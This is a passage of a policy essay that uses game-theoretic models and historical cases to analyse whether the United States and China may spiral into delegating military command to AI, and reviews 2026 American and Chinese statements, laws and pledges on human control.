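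Domestic politics can also raise d. Baliga and Sjöström describe a model, developed with Lucca, in which some leaders lose power only if they hold back while the rival does not. If losing office were as bad for such leaders as a further loss of 5, their d would rise from 5 to 10. Two such leaders would always delegate, even though the military danger had not changed.

The cascade also depends on delegation being a strategic complement, meaning that each state has more reason to delegate when the other is more likely to do so. This would not hold if two automated forces were likely enough to trigger each other. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (2019), Baliga and Sjöström study a simple bargaining game and find that choices are complements if conflict causes small losses and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. Faster command software could increase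 the advantage of moving first, but a war between nuclear powers would cause heavy losses.

### Certain about peace, uncertain about each other

In the cascade, each state fears that its rival may be one of the few that want to delegate. Acharya and Ramsay show that restraint can fail even without this fear. If both states are certain that both prefer restraint, and each is certain that the other is certain, they can still end up with the outcome neither wants.

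The states in the model are unsure how much of an advantage an attacker has, which affects them both. If the advantage is large, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if it is small, they are in a Stag Hunt. At least one of them can measure it only with a small error. For AI in command, the equivalent unknown might be how much better a machine-led headquarters performs than a human-led one. Both governments could test this in exercises, and their results would probably be close but not identical.

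Suppose the two states' readings never differ by more than 1 point, and a state with a reading above 1 is certain that it is in a Stag Hunt. State A has a reading of 3.5.

- A is certain that the game is a Stag Hunt.
- A knows that B's reading is at least 2.5, so B must be certain too.
- If B's reading is 2.5, B thinks A's could be as low as 1.5, which would still make A certain.
- But if A's reading were 1.5, A would think that B's could be as low as 0.5, and B would then not be certain.

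The chain of certainty therefore fails at the fourth step. A reading of 10.5 would extend it to ten steps, but the chain is finite whatever the reading.

Even a doubt this many steps removed can affect a state's decision. If there were a lowest reading at which a state would keep human control, a state with exactly that reading would think its rival's was as likely to be lower as higher. A rival with a lower reading would delegate, so p, the probability that the rival delegates, would be at least one half. With the original numbers (c = 4, m = 1, d = 10), a state delegates once p is above one third, so this state would delegate after all. So no such reading exists, and restraint never makes sense. Acharya and Ramsay prove that both states always defect, however high their readings and however small the errors.

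The theorem applies only if each state thinks it likely enough that its rival's reading is lower than its own, and the payoffs determine how likely that must be. In the main examples, a rival's reading is equally likely to be higher or lower, so the state's threshold for p must be below one half. When c is 4 and m is 1, d must be above 7 to meet this condition. If d is 5, the threshold is 75 percent, so a p of one half is too low and restraint can survive. In one example with a threshold of two thirds, both states can cooperate once their readings are a little more than twice the largest possible error.

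Acharya and Ramsay's model and the cascade begin from different kinds of doubt, but restraint is much safer in both when d is small. The cascade need not happen if better intelligence gives each government a good idea of the other's costs. But in Acharya and Ramsay's model, more accurate readings do not help at all as long as any error remains. The two states would need to learn about the Stag Hunt in a way that left neither in doubt about what the other knew, such as through a joint test.

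Governments do not reason through ten levels of belief, and Acharya and Ramsay describe the chain of beliefs as a metaphor for leaders' suspicions about how others see them. They say their model fits the First World War better than the Second, because governments before the First were unsure how much of an advantage attackers had, while the Second began with a Germany that wanted to change the existing order. They do not claim to know how often the model's conditions hold.

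Limited reasoning can protect states. If officials in the cascade with d at 10 took only the first two steps of reasoning after the initial 11 percent, the share delegating would stop at 33 percent. But officials can also skip these steps and decide that everybody will delegate eventually.

### What the models leave out

The models' conclusions depend on their assumptions, and nobody has measured c, m or d for a real government. Historical cases are more useful as illustrations of the models than as tests of them. Baliga and Sjöström begin with Thucydides' account of the Peloponnesian War. Envoys from Corcyra told Athens that Sparta was already preparing for war, so Athens should accept Corcyra as an ally while it could. Envoys from Corinth criticised the Spartans for waiting to be attacked. Athens and Sparta each came to believe that war was certain, and war followed. But as Baliga and Sjöström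 admit, people who explain wars from their own reading of history will always disagree, and in many cases fear and greed probably both played a part.

The states in the cascade and in Acharya and Ramsay's model choose only once. Real rivals choose repeatedly, and *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) shows that the fear of setting off a race can then hold them back. They can also learn from each other's behaviour, so a state whose rival had reacted at human speed in several crises would have grounds to lower its p. The lack of learning is a more serious flaw in a model of warships, which everyone can watch being built, than in a model of command software. Two governments that cannot see into each other's headquarters are fairly close to players who choose at the same time without seeing each other's choice.

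Delegation also comes in degrees, while the states in these models either act or do not. A slightly frightened state might automate a little more of its target selection and stop there. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon, 2011) gives a reason to think that some races end at an intermediate level of arms. In its model, states can build weapons over many periods, keep them and attack at any time. If an attacker needs three times as many weapons as the defender to win, two equal states each build once and then stop, because a state that built again alone would have only a two-to-one advantage. If twice as many are enough, they each build twice. The closer the required ratio is to one to one, the longer they continue.

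A delegation spiral might stop in the same way, when one more step by the rival would no longer be decisive. However, the states in Fearon's model stop later if a rival can get further ahead before anyone notices, and a software change is very hard to notice. Delegation may also be harder to reverse than his model suggests. A state can store missiles it no longer needs, but officers who have stopped planning campaigns themselves would need time to relearn how.

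The formal models also have only two players. Schelling considered two armed watchmen in a dark building, each likely to shoot at anything that moves. They would be safer if both agreed to be slower to shoot, but the possibility of a real burglar limits how much slower either is willing to be. The United States and China are in a similar position if each also worries about Russia or some other power.

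Delegation becomes more common as rivals are added to the worked example. Suppose a state loses d if any rival has delegated and gains m only if none has. With d at 5, 20 percent of states delegate when there is one rival and 39 percent when there are two. With three rivals the share is 50 percent, so four careful governments would delegate almost as often as two that assumed the worst.

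## Whether unverifiable restraint defeats itself

The argument for a delegation spiral concludes that restraint defeats itself if nobody can verify it. That conclusion combines three claims about state B's restraint, which state A cannot see:

- It earns B no reassurance, because A stays as worried as before.
- It leaves B exposed if A delegates.
- It makes A more likely to delegate.

B's restraint defeats itself, strictly speaking, only if it makes A more likely to delegate. It could fail to earn A's trust, and even cause B to lose a war, without affecting whether A delegates.

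### What a rival cannot see

If B's restraint is invisible, A's analysts see the same headquarters, exercises and official statements whether B's officers make the decisions or only approve an AI's. A therefore acts as it would if B had secretly delegated. Delegation that stays completely hidden likewise provokes nobody. A and B might still both delegate, as in the cascade, because each worries about what states in general might do, but B's actual choice would not have influenced A's.

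Game theory offers some support for this objection. A player who moves first can often gain by committing to a course of action, because the other player has to adapt to it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this advantage disappears if the second player's view of the first move is even slightly unreliable. Suppose A is convinced that B has delegated decisions to software. If A hears that B's officers are overruling the software, it will attribute the report to bad intelligence, so B cannot change A's mind by showing restraint. A would likewise dismiss a report of delegation if it were convinced that B's officers were in charge.

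Bagwell's result needs strong assumptions. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that the result depends on each player making a definite choice. If players can randomise, there is an outcome close to the one with perfect observation, as long as errors are rare. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, a first move can become worthless in many games if observing it takes even a little effort or money, but it regains its value if players reason imperfectly. Real governments reason imperfectly and are seldom certain either way, so A will probably pay some attention to whatever it can see of B.

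### Uneven visibility

A can see much of what B builds, which might frighten it, but cannot see B's rule that an officer must make the decision, which might calm it.

Suppose B buys a system that could run a campaign by itself, and A thinks that four in ten states with such a system let it make the decisions. A therefore estimates p, the probability that B has delegated, at 40 percent. That is above the threshold of one third in the worked example, so A delegates. Even if B has a strict rule that its officers decide, the rule does not affect A's decision, because A is reacting to the purchase.

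Even civilian technology can affect such estimates. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. An American promise about who makes command decisions would have to overcome this impression.

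The model in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2023) can show how uneven visibility affects restraint. One state chooses restraint or aggression, and its rival gets a report of that choice before making its own. The rival always recognises aggression but sometimes mistakes restraint for aggression. Each state also thinks the other might be aggressive whatever happens.

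The worked example fits this model if delegation replaces aggression. With the original numbers (c = 4, m = 1, d = 10), a first mover that delegates loses 4, because the rival sees this and usually delegates too. A first mover that keeps human control loses 10 if the rival delegates, so restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival delegates is 40 percent or less. If each state sees a 20 percent chance that the other will delegate regardless, the outcome depends on how often restraint looks like delegation.

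| How often restraint looks like delegation | First mover | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 25% of the time | Keeps human control | Delegates only if it sees signs of delegation |
| 25% to 50% | Delegates | Delegates |
| More than 50% | May keep human control | May keep human control, whatever it sees |

In the bottom row, signs of delegation are so common that they mean little. Both states can ignore them, although both might also delegate. In the middle row, the signs are convincing enough to alarm the rival but wrong often enough to make restraint too risky. Partial evidence about a headquarters can therefore be more dangerous than none, which is similar to the "so-so signals are worst" effect that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe.

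Even in the middle row, where restraint looks like delegation 30 percent of the time, restraint makes the rival less likely to delegate. If the first mover kept human control, there would be a 44 percent chance that the rival delegated. If the first mover delegated, the rival would be certain to do the same. That difference is still not large enough to justify the risk the first mover would take by keeping human control.

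### A secret machine and an unused one

Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* takes hidden delegation to its extreme. The Soviet Union has built a "doomsday machine" that will automatically destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, and nobody can switch it off. A rogue American general sends his bombers to attack before the Soviet leader has announced the machine. Because no American knew about it, it has neither deterred anyone nor led the United States to build one of its own. The Soviet Union also kept its real Perimeter system secret.

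In the film, the Soviet ambassador explains that his government built the machine after reading in the *New York Times* that the Americans were working on something similar. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, then says he had commissioned a study of such a machine and rejected the idea. If the newspaper had heard about this study, the Soviets learned that the Americans were interested but not that they had decided against it. A film is not evidence of how governments behave, but the plot shows how a state could delegate to a machine in response to a rival that had never done so.

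In the opposite case, a state installs an automated command system but never lets it make a decision. Its rival would see the same thing if the system were in charge, so any alarm comes from the installation. The state could have avoided that alarm, and shown restraint more visibly, by not installing the system.

Countries with unused nuclear capabilities have alarmed their rivals in this way. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Fuhrmann reports that he and Sarah Kreps counted 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants to stop it from getting the bomb. But the ability to build a weapon does not always cause fear. In the early 1980s, Belgium could probably have built a bomb about as quickly as Argentina. Other governments worried about Argentina, which had an active programme to produce the material for a bomb.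 Fuhrmann finds no indication that the possibility of a Belgian bomb affected anyone's dealings with Belgium.

A country with nuclear technology can stop short of a weapon in ways other countries can see. It can join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, avoid work on explosives that has no civilian use, and not build a test site. Command software offers few such stopping points because it can look the same whether a military staff consults it or obeys it.

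A state that installs the system but leaves it idle loses less when it discovers that its rival has delegated, provided officers can hand over to the system within hours. If this reduces d from 10 to 7, for example, the state can keep human control until p reaches 50 percent instead of 33. But the same readiness may raise the rival's estimate of p, so the state has to weigh the added safety against the risk of alarming its rival.

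### What unseen restraint is worth

Unseen restraint can still be the better choice. In the worked example, it has a lower expected loss than delegating when p is 20 percent (2 against 3.2), but a higher one when p is 50 percent (5 against 3.5). The state's choice does not affect p, because its rival cannot see that choice.

A state that cannot prove its restraint misses out on the benefit of reassurance. If proof would lower p from 50 percent to 20, it would cut the state's expected loss from 5 to 2. But restraint would defeat itself only if it raised p. If p is 20 percent when the state delegates, restraint becomes the worse choice only if it pushes p above 32 percent.

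Incomplete proof can still be useful. Patell and Guest consider the related problem of how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that raising a rival's confidence somewhat might be enough to prevent it from starting a war. In the worked example on delegation, evidence that lowered p from 35 to 30 percent would change the decision.

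A rival's doubt can even protect the state that shows restraint. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström 2008) models a large power that considers attacking a small one that may have secretly acquired advanced weapons. Some leaders of the large power would attack only if they knew that the small power was unarmed. The small power would therefore have a strong reason to arm if inspections always revealed the truth. It has less reason to arm if it can refuse inspections, because doubt may then deter an attack even when it has no weapons.

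Saddam Hussein seems to have relied on this kind of doubt. He told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, then rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about this because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 anyway. As Baliga and Sjöström note, ambiguity hides information and can lead to serious mistakes. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) also finds that deterrence by doubt is the best arrangement only under limited conditions, and that ambiguity can otherwise lead to arming and conflict.

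If a state's officers are still in charge, whether it benefits from a rival's doubt about that depends on the rival. An opportunist may hesitate to attack a headquarters that might respond at machine speed, but a frightened rival will see the same uncertainty as a reason to delegate command to AI. The state would like only the frightened rival to know the truth, but it may not know which kind it faces.

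### The fear of setting off a race

Governments usually make such decisions more than once. If a state delegates today, its rival may delegate tomorrow, and the first state would then have accepted the drawbacks of delegating for only a temporary advantage. Balsgaard added this concern to Baliga and Sjöström's arms race model by letting two states choose repeatedly whether to build nuclear weapons.

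As in the original model, states with c below m gain by delegating when the other state does not, and "dominant strategy doves", with c above d, never delegate. In the equilibrium Balsgaard describes, if neither state has delegated, both continue to hold back. Once either delegates, both do so from then on, unless they are doves.

The table applies his formula to the range of costs used for the cascade, with c spread evenly from 0 to 9 and m equal to 1. A loss in the next round counts nine tenths as much as a loss in this one.

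| d | Share of doves | Share delegating if states choose once | Share delegating in the first round of repeated play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 13% | 10% |
| 5 | 44% | 20% | 6% |
| 8 | 11% | 50% | 2% |

Repeated play makes delegation less common in every row. Even some states that would gain from being the only one to delegate hold back because they fear setting off a race.

When states choose only once whether to delegate command decisions to AI, having more doves reduces delegation because each state has less reason to fear the other. When states choose repeatedly, having more doves increases delegation because a state that delegates against a dove can keep its advantage permanently. Restraint can therefore defeat itself by encouraging a rival to delegate, if the rival believes the restraint is unconditional. Balsgaard recommends that governments make clear they would reconsider their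 restraint if others armed.

Unverifiable restraint is partly protected from this danger. In Balsgaard's model, a dove can live in peace with an aggressive rival that does not know it faces a dove, because the rival worries about retaliation. The rival would arm if it knew its opponent was a dove.

These results depend on the other side eventually noticing delegation. In Balsgaard's model, each state sees every past choice. Suppose instead that a state with c of 0.5 delegates in secret, while its rival keeps human control but would retaliate on finding out. The state gains 0.5 per round until it is discovered and loses 0.5 per round afterwards. Delegation is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 11 percent per round. For a state with c of 0.2, the threshold is 44 percent. Fairly weak intelligence can therefore deter the first state, but the lower c is, the better the intelligence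 has to be.

A rival may also notice secret delegation once it becomes useful, because a state that delegates mainly for speed gains little until it reacts faster in a crisis or war. But if the war ended quickly, the rival might have no chance to respond, and fear of a later race would not restrain anyone.

The rival also has to avoid seeing delegation where there is none. Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a version of their model in which two states repeatedly take turns moving first, and each cares only about the current round. Two peaceful states eventually learn to trust each other if both know when one has misread the other, but they can become trapped in permanent conflict if misreadings are private, even if they are very rare. A state that sees its rival act aggressively does not know that the rival is responding to an earlier mistake, so it does not excuse the behaviour.

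Balsgaard's optimism has some historical support. In the 1960s, forecasters expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the end of the 1970s, but there were only nine in 2015. He thinks the fear of setting off a race could explain this, although other scholars credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty or domestic politics. Nuclear programmes are also easier to detect than a change in how officers use software. However, Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) point out in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* that long periods of disarmed peace are rare, even though repeated dealings should in theory help states cooperate.

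### When a rival disbelieves a promise

A promise to keep humans in charge could do harm if the rival saw it as a trick. Suppose that before B's promise, A puts p, the probability that B has secretly delegated, at 20 percent. If states that have secretly delegated make such promises twice as often as states that have not, the promise should raise A's estimate to 33 percent. A might expect that ratio if it thought honest governments avoided promises that could limit them later, while dishonest ones promised freely. If both kinds of state are equally likely to make the promise, p stays at 20 percent.

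Promises not to use nuclear weapons first are a useful comparison. In *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Talmadge, Narang and Michelini (2024) examine such pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India. They conclude that adversaries believe a pledge only if relations are already fairly good or the pledging country's military cannot strike first. Otherwise, adversaries still assume a first strike is possible. This suggests that disbelieved promises usually bring little benefit, but not that they make the rival more afraid.

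A more troubling case is the American decision to give up biological weapons. President Richard Nixon ended the offensive programme in November 1969, and American and foreign journalists watched as the government disposed of its stocks. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to create a huge new programme using genetic engineering. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), distrust of Nixon's decision was an important factor. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial.

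The United States had shown real restraint and made much of it public, but still failed to convince its rival. It may have helped create that disbelief. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes a history of the Soviet programme by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg, who suggest that American intelligence may have inadvertently encouraged the Soviet effort by spreading false stories about a continuing secret American programme. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they believed the United States was doing the same.

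American restraint therefore brought little reassurance, but it probably did not cause the Soviet build-up. If Soviet leaders built weapons because they feared American ones, they would have had at least as much reason to do so had the American programme continued openly. The false stories may have done more harm than the restraint. A government could make the same mistake if it encouraged rumours about its AI to deter attack while its officers remained in charge.

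### Pressure at home

Restraint can also collapse without any reaction from the rival. A general who wants to automate command can point to the rival's new systems, while an official who wants to keep people in charge has to cite accidents that have not happened and a level of trust that nobody can measure. Restraint may become harder to defend the longer it goes on without a visible benefit.

People who want a new programme can exploit this kind of uncertainty, as Soviet scientists did. In the early 1970s the biochemist Ovchinnikov, who advised the Soviet leadership on science, wanted his country to catch up with the West in biology. Zilinskas thinks he probably concluded that stressing military uses was the quickest way to get support. Ovchinnikov could warn that the Pentagon was likely to make weapons with genetic engineering, and American restraint was not visible enough to prove him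 wrong. He reportedly said that leaders who would not pay for ten drugs would fully support one weapon, although the quotation may be apocryphal.

Elected leaders may face little punishment for abandoning restraint. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to penalise a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if doing so seemed to benefit the United States.

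## What American and Chinese conduct shows so far

The United States and China are both putting AI into their armed forces, and each accuses the other of doing so recklessly. A delegation spiral would involve more than this, with officials citing a rival's delegation, real or suspected, as a reason for their own. Their decisions would follow the rival's and would be hard to explain if the rival had kept human control.

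Stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, because an official who wants money for drones will mention China, much as the US Air Force once gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. Timing can mislead too, because both countries are responding to the same advances in commercial AI. A better test is whether a government would have made the same decision against a rival whose officers were firmly in charge. The United States probably would have made most of its decisions so far anyway. Chinese decisions are harder to judge because the public evidence is mainly statements.

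### The dispute with Anthropic

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made his case for autonomy during a dispute with Anthropic. He took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and began to examine its contracts with the company, whose Claude was then the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026). Anthropic ruled out the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

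SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* describes a podcast in which Michael gave his side of the talks. Over three months he put scenarios to the company, including a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and he says it offered an exception for each. He wanted general permission for "all lawful use" instead, because he could not predict every use over the next 20 years. Anthropic, which disputes parts of his account, replied that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. In the worked example's terms, the company was arguing about c, the cost of delegating, and Michael mostly about d, the loss from being the only side that has not delegated.

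On 27 February 2026, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for threats from foreign adversaries. President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

China is part of Michael's case. According to SecurityWeek, the military wants its uncrewed weapons in the air and under water to act more independently so that it can keep up with China and other rivals, which "could do the same". The argument for a spiral requires only this kind of fear about what China might do. But Michael's examples would apply whether humans or AI commanded China's forces. The hypersonic missile would be just as fast under human command, and a laser that protects sleeping soldiers would be just as useful against drones with human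 pilots.

Michael also said the military was working out how much autonomy to allow based on the risk, and he considered a counterattack on a missile in space low-risk. By that standard, theatre command should be among the last things it automates.

### The rule on human judgment

Seven weeks before the break with Anthropic, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That amounts to claiming that d is larger than c, although he was writing about adopting AI in general and gave no evidence for the ranking. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days and to get the newest models to the troops within 30 days of their public release. He also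 set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not a law.

The strategy's public text mentions neither human judgment nor Directive 3000.09, the policy under which the design of an autonomous weapon must leave its operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The text therefore does not remove that requirement, although Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that the strategy "apparently removed" it. But Hegseth did order officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy, and the new board could presumably waive the requirement because it is a policy, not a law. Part of the strategy is also in a classified annex.

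The directive was still in force in June 2026, when a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cited it as current policy. By then Trump had ordered a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Public reporting does not make clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

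CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. Regular updates make sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but they also mean that a Chinese planner reassured by the rule on human judgment could rely on it only until the next review.

The Department of Defense directive requires less than American officials sometimes suggest. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz (2025), who was responsible for updating the directive in 2022, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that no such requirement exists. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and it requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons. A weapon that selects its own targets after a person activates it can meet both conditions.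 A suspicious reader in Beijing who compared the official's statement with the directive might conclude that the Americans were lying, when the official may only have been careless.

Trump's memorandum also contains the clearest official statement that a rival's lack of human control is a reason to hurry. He wrote that competitors had deployed AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties" while bureaucracy held the United States back. He did not name China or give an example.

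The argument for a spiral predicts this kind of reasoning, but the reasoning takes up only one sentence, and the sentence before it blames previous administrations. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed. Most of the memorandum's orders concern faster purchasing, more computing power and more training, which officials could want without believing that China has delegated command.

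Trump kept some limits. AI systems have to respect the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals. They also have to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. A system could meet that definition while making all the decisions itself, as long as a person watched it and stepped in when it went wrong. Trump also told the intelligence agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI and how other countries use it. In the worked example, that would be an attempt to better estimate p, the probability that the rival has delegated.

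### The drone command and the Senate's rules

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be a headquarters under a four-star officer, responsible for drones and other uncrewed systems across the armed forces. It would not put machines in command. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, writes that it is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technological change.

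The organisers want the Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They describe its mission as building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the weapons used against them. Hegseth compared cheap drones to the longbows with which a smaller English army beat armoured French soldiers at Agincourt in 1415. None of these reasons concerns who makes decisions in the Chinese military. A Senate committee had recommended a similar command in June, so the plan was not a sudden response to a Chinese move either.

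The Senate Armed Services Committee included that recommendation in a draft defence bill it finished on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would keep records of how each weapon selected its targets and a database of failures and near misses. The bill would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

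According to NOTUS, the bill would also forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. This would extend the rule from weapons to planning at headquarters, but the bill does not specify what that judgment would involve.

The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which came largely from Democrats, without any proof that China would accept similar limits. That is some evidence against a spiral. But the senators also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion, and Liang thought the Senate's rules might not pass Congress. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy had to consider what adversaries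 were doing, because the United States would have to respond to their new capabilities.

### Chinese statements

China's defence ministry commented on the Anthropic dispute on 11 March 2026, when a reporter asked its spokesman, Jiang Bin, about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies and its use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and giving algorithms power over life and death, and said that the world of *The Terminator* could one day come true. He was describing the United States with the same film that Robert Work had used when he worried about competitors who "go to Terminators".

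The English and Chinese versions of his answer differ. In the English text of China's Ministry of National Defense's *Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI*, he says that "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control. The Chinese text has no such sentence and says only that people should take the lead in military uses of AI. Foreign readers therefore got a firmer promise than Chinese readers, though a translator may have added it. Even the English version doesn't specify which weapon systems are "relevant".

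Jiang's warning is evidence that the Chinese government fears American delegation of military decisions to AI, or at least wants others to think so. He spoke of war decisions and not only of weapons, so his remarks bear more directly on high command than most American statements do. He did not say that China would respond by delegating too, and he called for the United Nations to lead on governing AI. But a government that planned to copy the Pentagon might say the same, and China may have other reasons to criticise the United States.

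The two countries came closer to a spiral in an exchange about hacking. In March 2026, a Chinese television reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to find weaknesses in China's power grids. The reports quoted a person familiar with the Pentagon's position, who called this a response to China and its "lack of guardrails". The spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that American cyberattacks predated AI and that China would protect itself "with all measures necessary" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Each side presented its conduct as a response to the other's. However, the evidence for the American side comes from one unnamed person, and neither side mentioned military command.

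Chinese official documents show both worry and ambition about AI. In a 2021 position paper quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026), China warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and escalate conflicts. China's latest five-year plan gives AI a central place and calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A military that expects the battlefield "singularity" imagined by Chinese scholars might prepare to hand command to AI or look for ways to avoid doing so.

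Purchases of software would be just as ambiguous. An order for a campaign-planning system would suggest that Chinese commanders want AI advice, but it wouldn't show whether they would feel free to reject it. The Communist Party's interests could point either way. Lonergan notes that China sees the risks of AI partly as a matter of regime and party security. The party might insist on human command if it worries about losing control of its software, or prefer machines if it worries about disloyal officers, as Horowitz suggests some autocrats would.

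### What the two countries have promised

The American and Chinese pledges on human control differ in what they cover and in how firmly anyone has stated them.

| Date | Source of the wording | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | American account of a meeting between Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in early warning, and all conventional war |
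| September 2026 | Chinese account of a meeting between Trump and Xi | AI in general, which "must be kept under human control" | What control means, and how it applies to armed forces |
| September 2026 | American account of the same meeting | A dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting incidents | Who makes military decisions |
| November 2026 | Television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | "Major military actions" | Which actions are major, and what people must do |

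Only the 2024 pledge covers a specific decision. The Chinese wording from September 2026 is broader, but so general that almost any arrangement could satisfy it. Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the incident channel have no enforcement or verification.

Bessent's account of the agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI would matter most for theatre command. After the two leaders met in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without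 human involvement.

These promises differ in scope. The first would cover a single drone strike, while the last might cover only the start of a campaign, after which software could direct the fighting. All of them require people to be involved but not to decide, so an officer who approves a plan without reading it would meet the requirement. No written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, so the Chinese government could later say it had understood something else.

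Game theorists use "cheap talk" to mean statements that require no sacrifice and bind nobody, and Bessent's account comes close to that. The leaders' discussion of the subject may still have some value, but it would give a Chinese or American planner little reason to change an estimate of p.

UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have gone on for more than a decade without producing binding rules. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch urged governments meeting there to support a draft treaty. The United States has long preferred nonbinding commitments, and Russia, which objects to the phrase "meaningful human control", has also resisted binding rules. Because the talks are about weapons, any rules they produce may well not apply to planning software in a headquarters.

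### Other explanations

Most of these American decisions would make sense even if Chinese officers made every decision themselves. Missile speed explains the interest in automating Golden Dome. Jamming explains why armed forces want drones that can keep fighting without a link to a pilot. The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have shown every military what AI tools can do, and Lonergan thinks they underline the technology's advantages. Fear of drones is also enough to explain a Pentagon order in October 2026 to speed up defences against them. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who justified the effort by contrasting a "fast-moving threat" with a "slow-moving bureaucracy".

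Nearly all the American documents express frustration with that bureaucracy. Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael believes the Pentagon has long made too little use of AI. Hegseth's strategy gives officers reasons to use more AI whatever China does. He ordered the Pentagon's AI office to rank projects by speed and impact, and to measure how much people use each system. Future funding will depend mainly on measurements like these. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face budget reviews.

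Industry also influences American conduct. Hegseth wrote that commercial innovation was fuelling the race, and he wanted to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are investing in AI. Because of that investment, the military would have powerful new software to try even if China had none.

China still matters under these explanations, because without a powerful rival the United States would worry less about hypersonic missiles and have less reason to hurry. But that is an ordinary arms race, in which states respond to each other's weapons. In a delegation spiral, they also respond to each other's loss of human control, and the only official American text that clearly shows this response is Trump's sentence about competitors' weak oversight.

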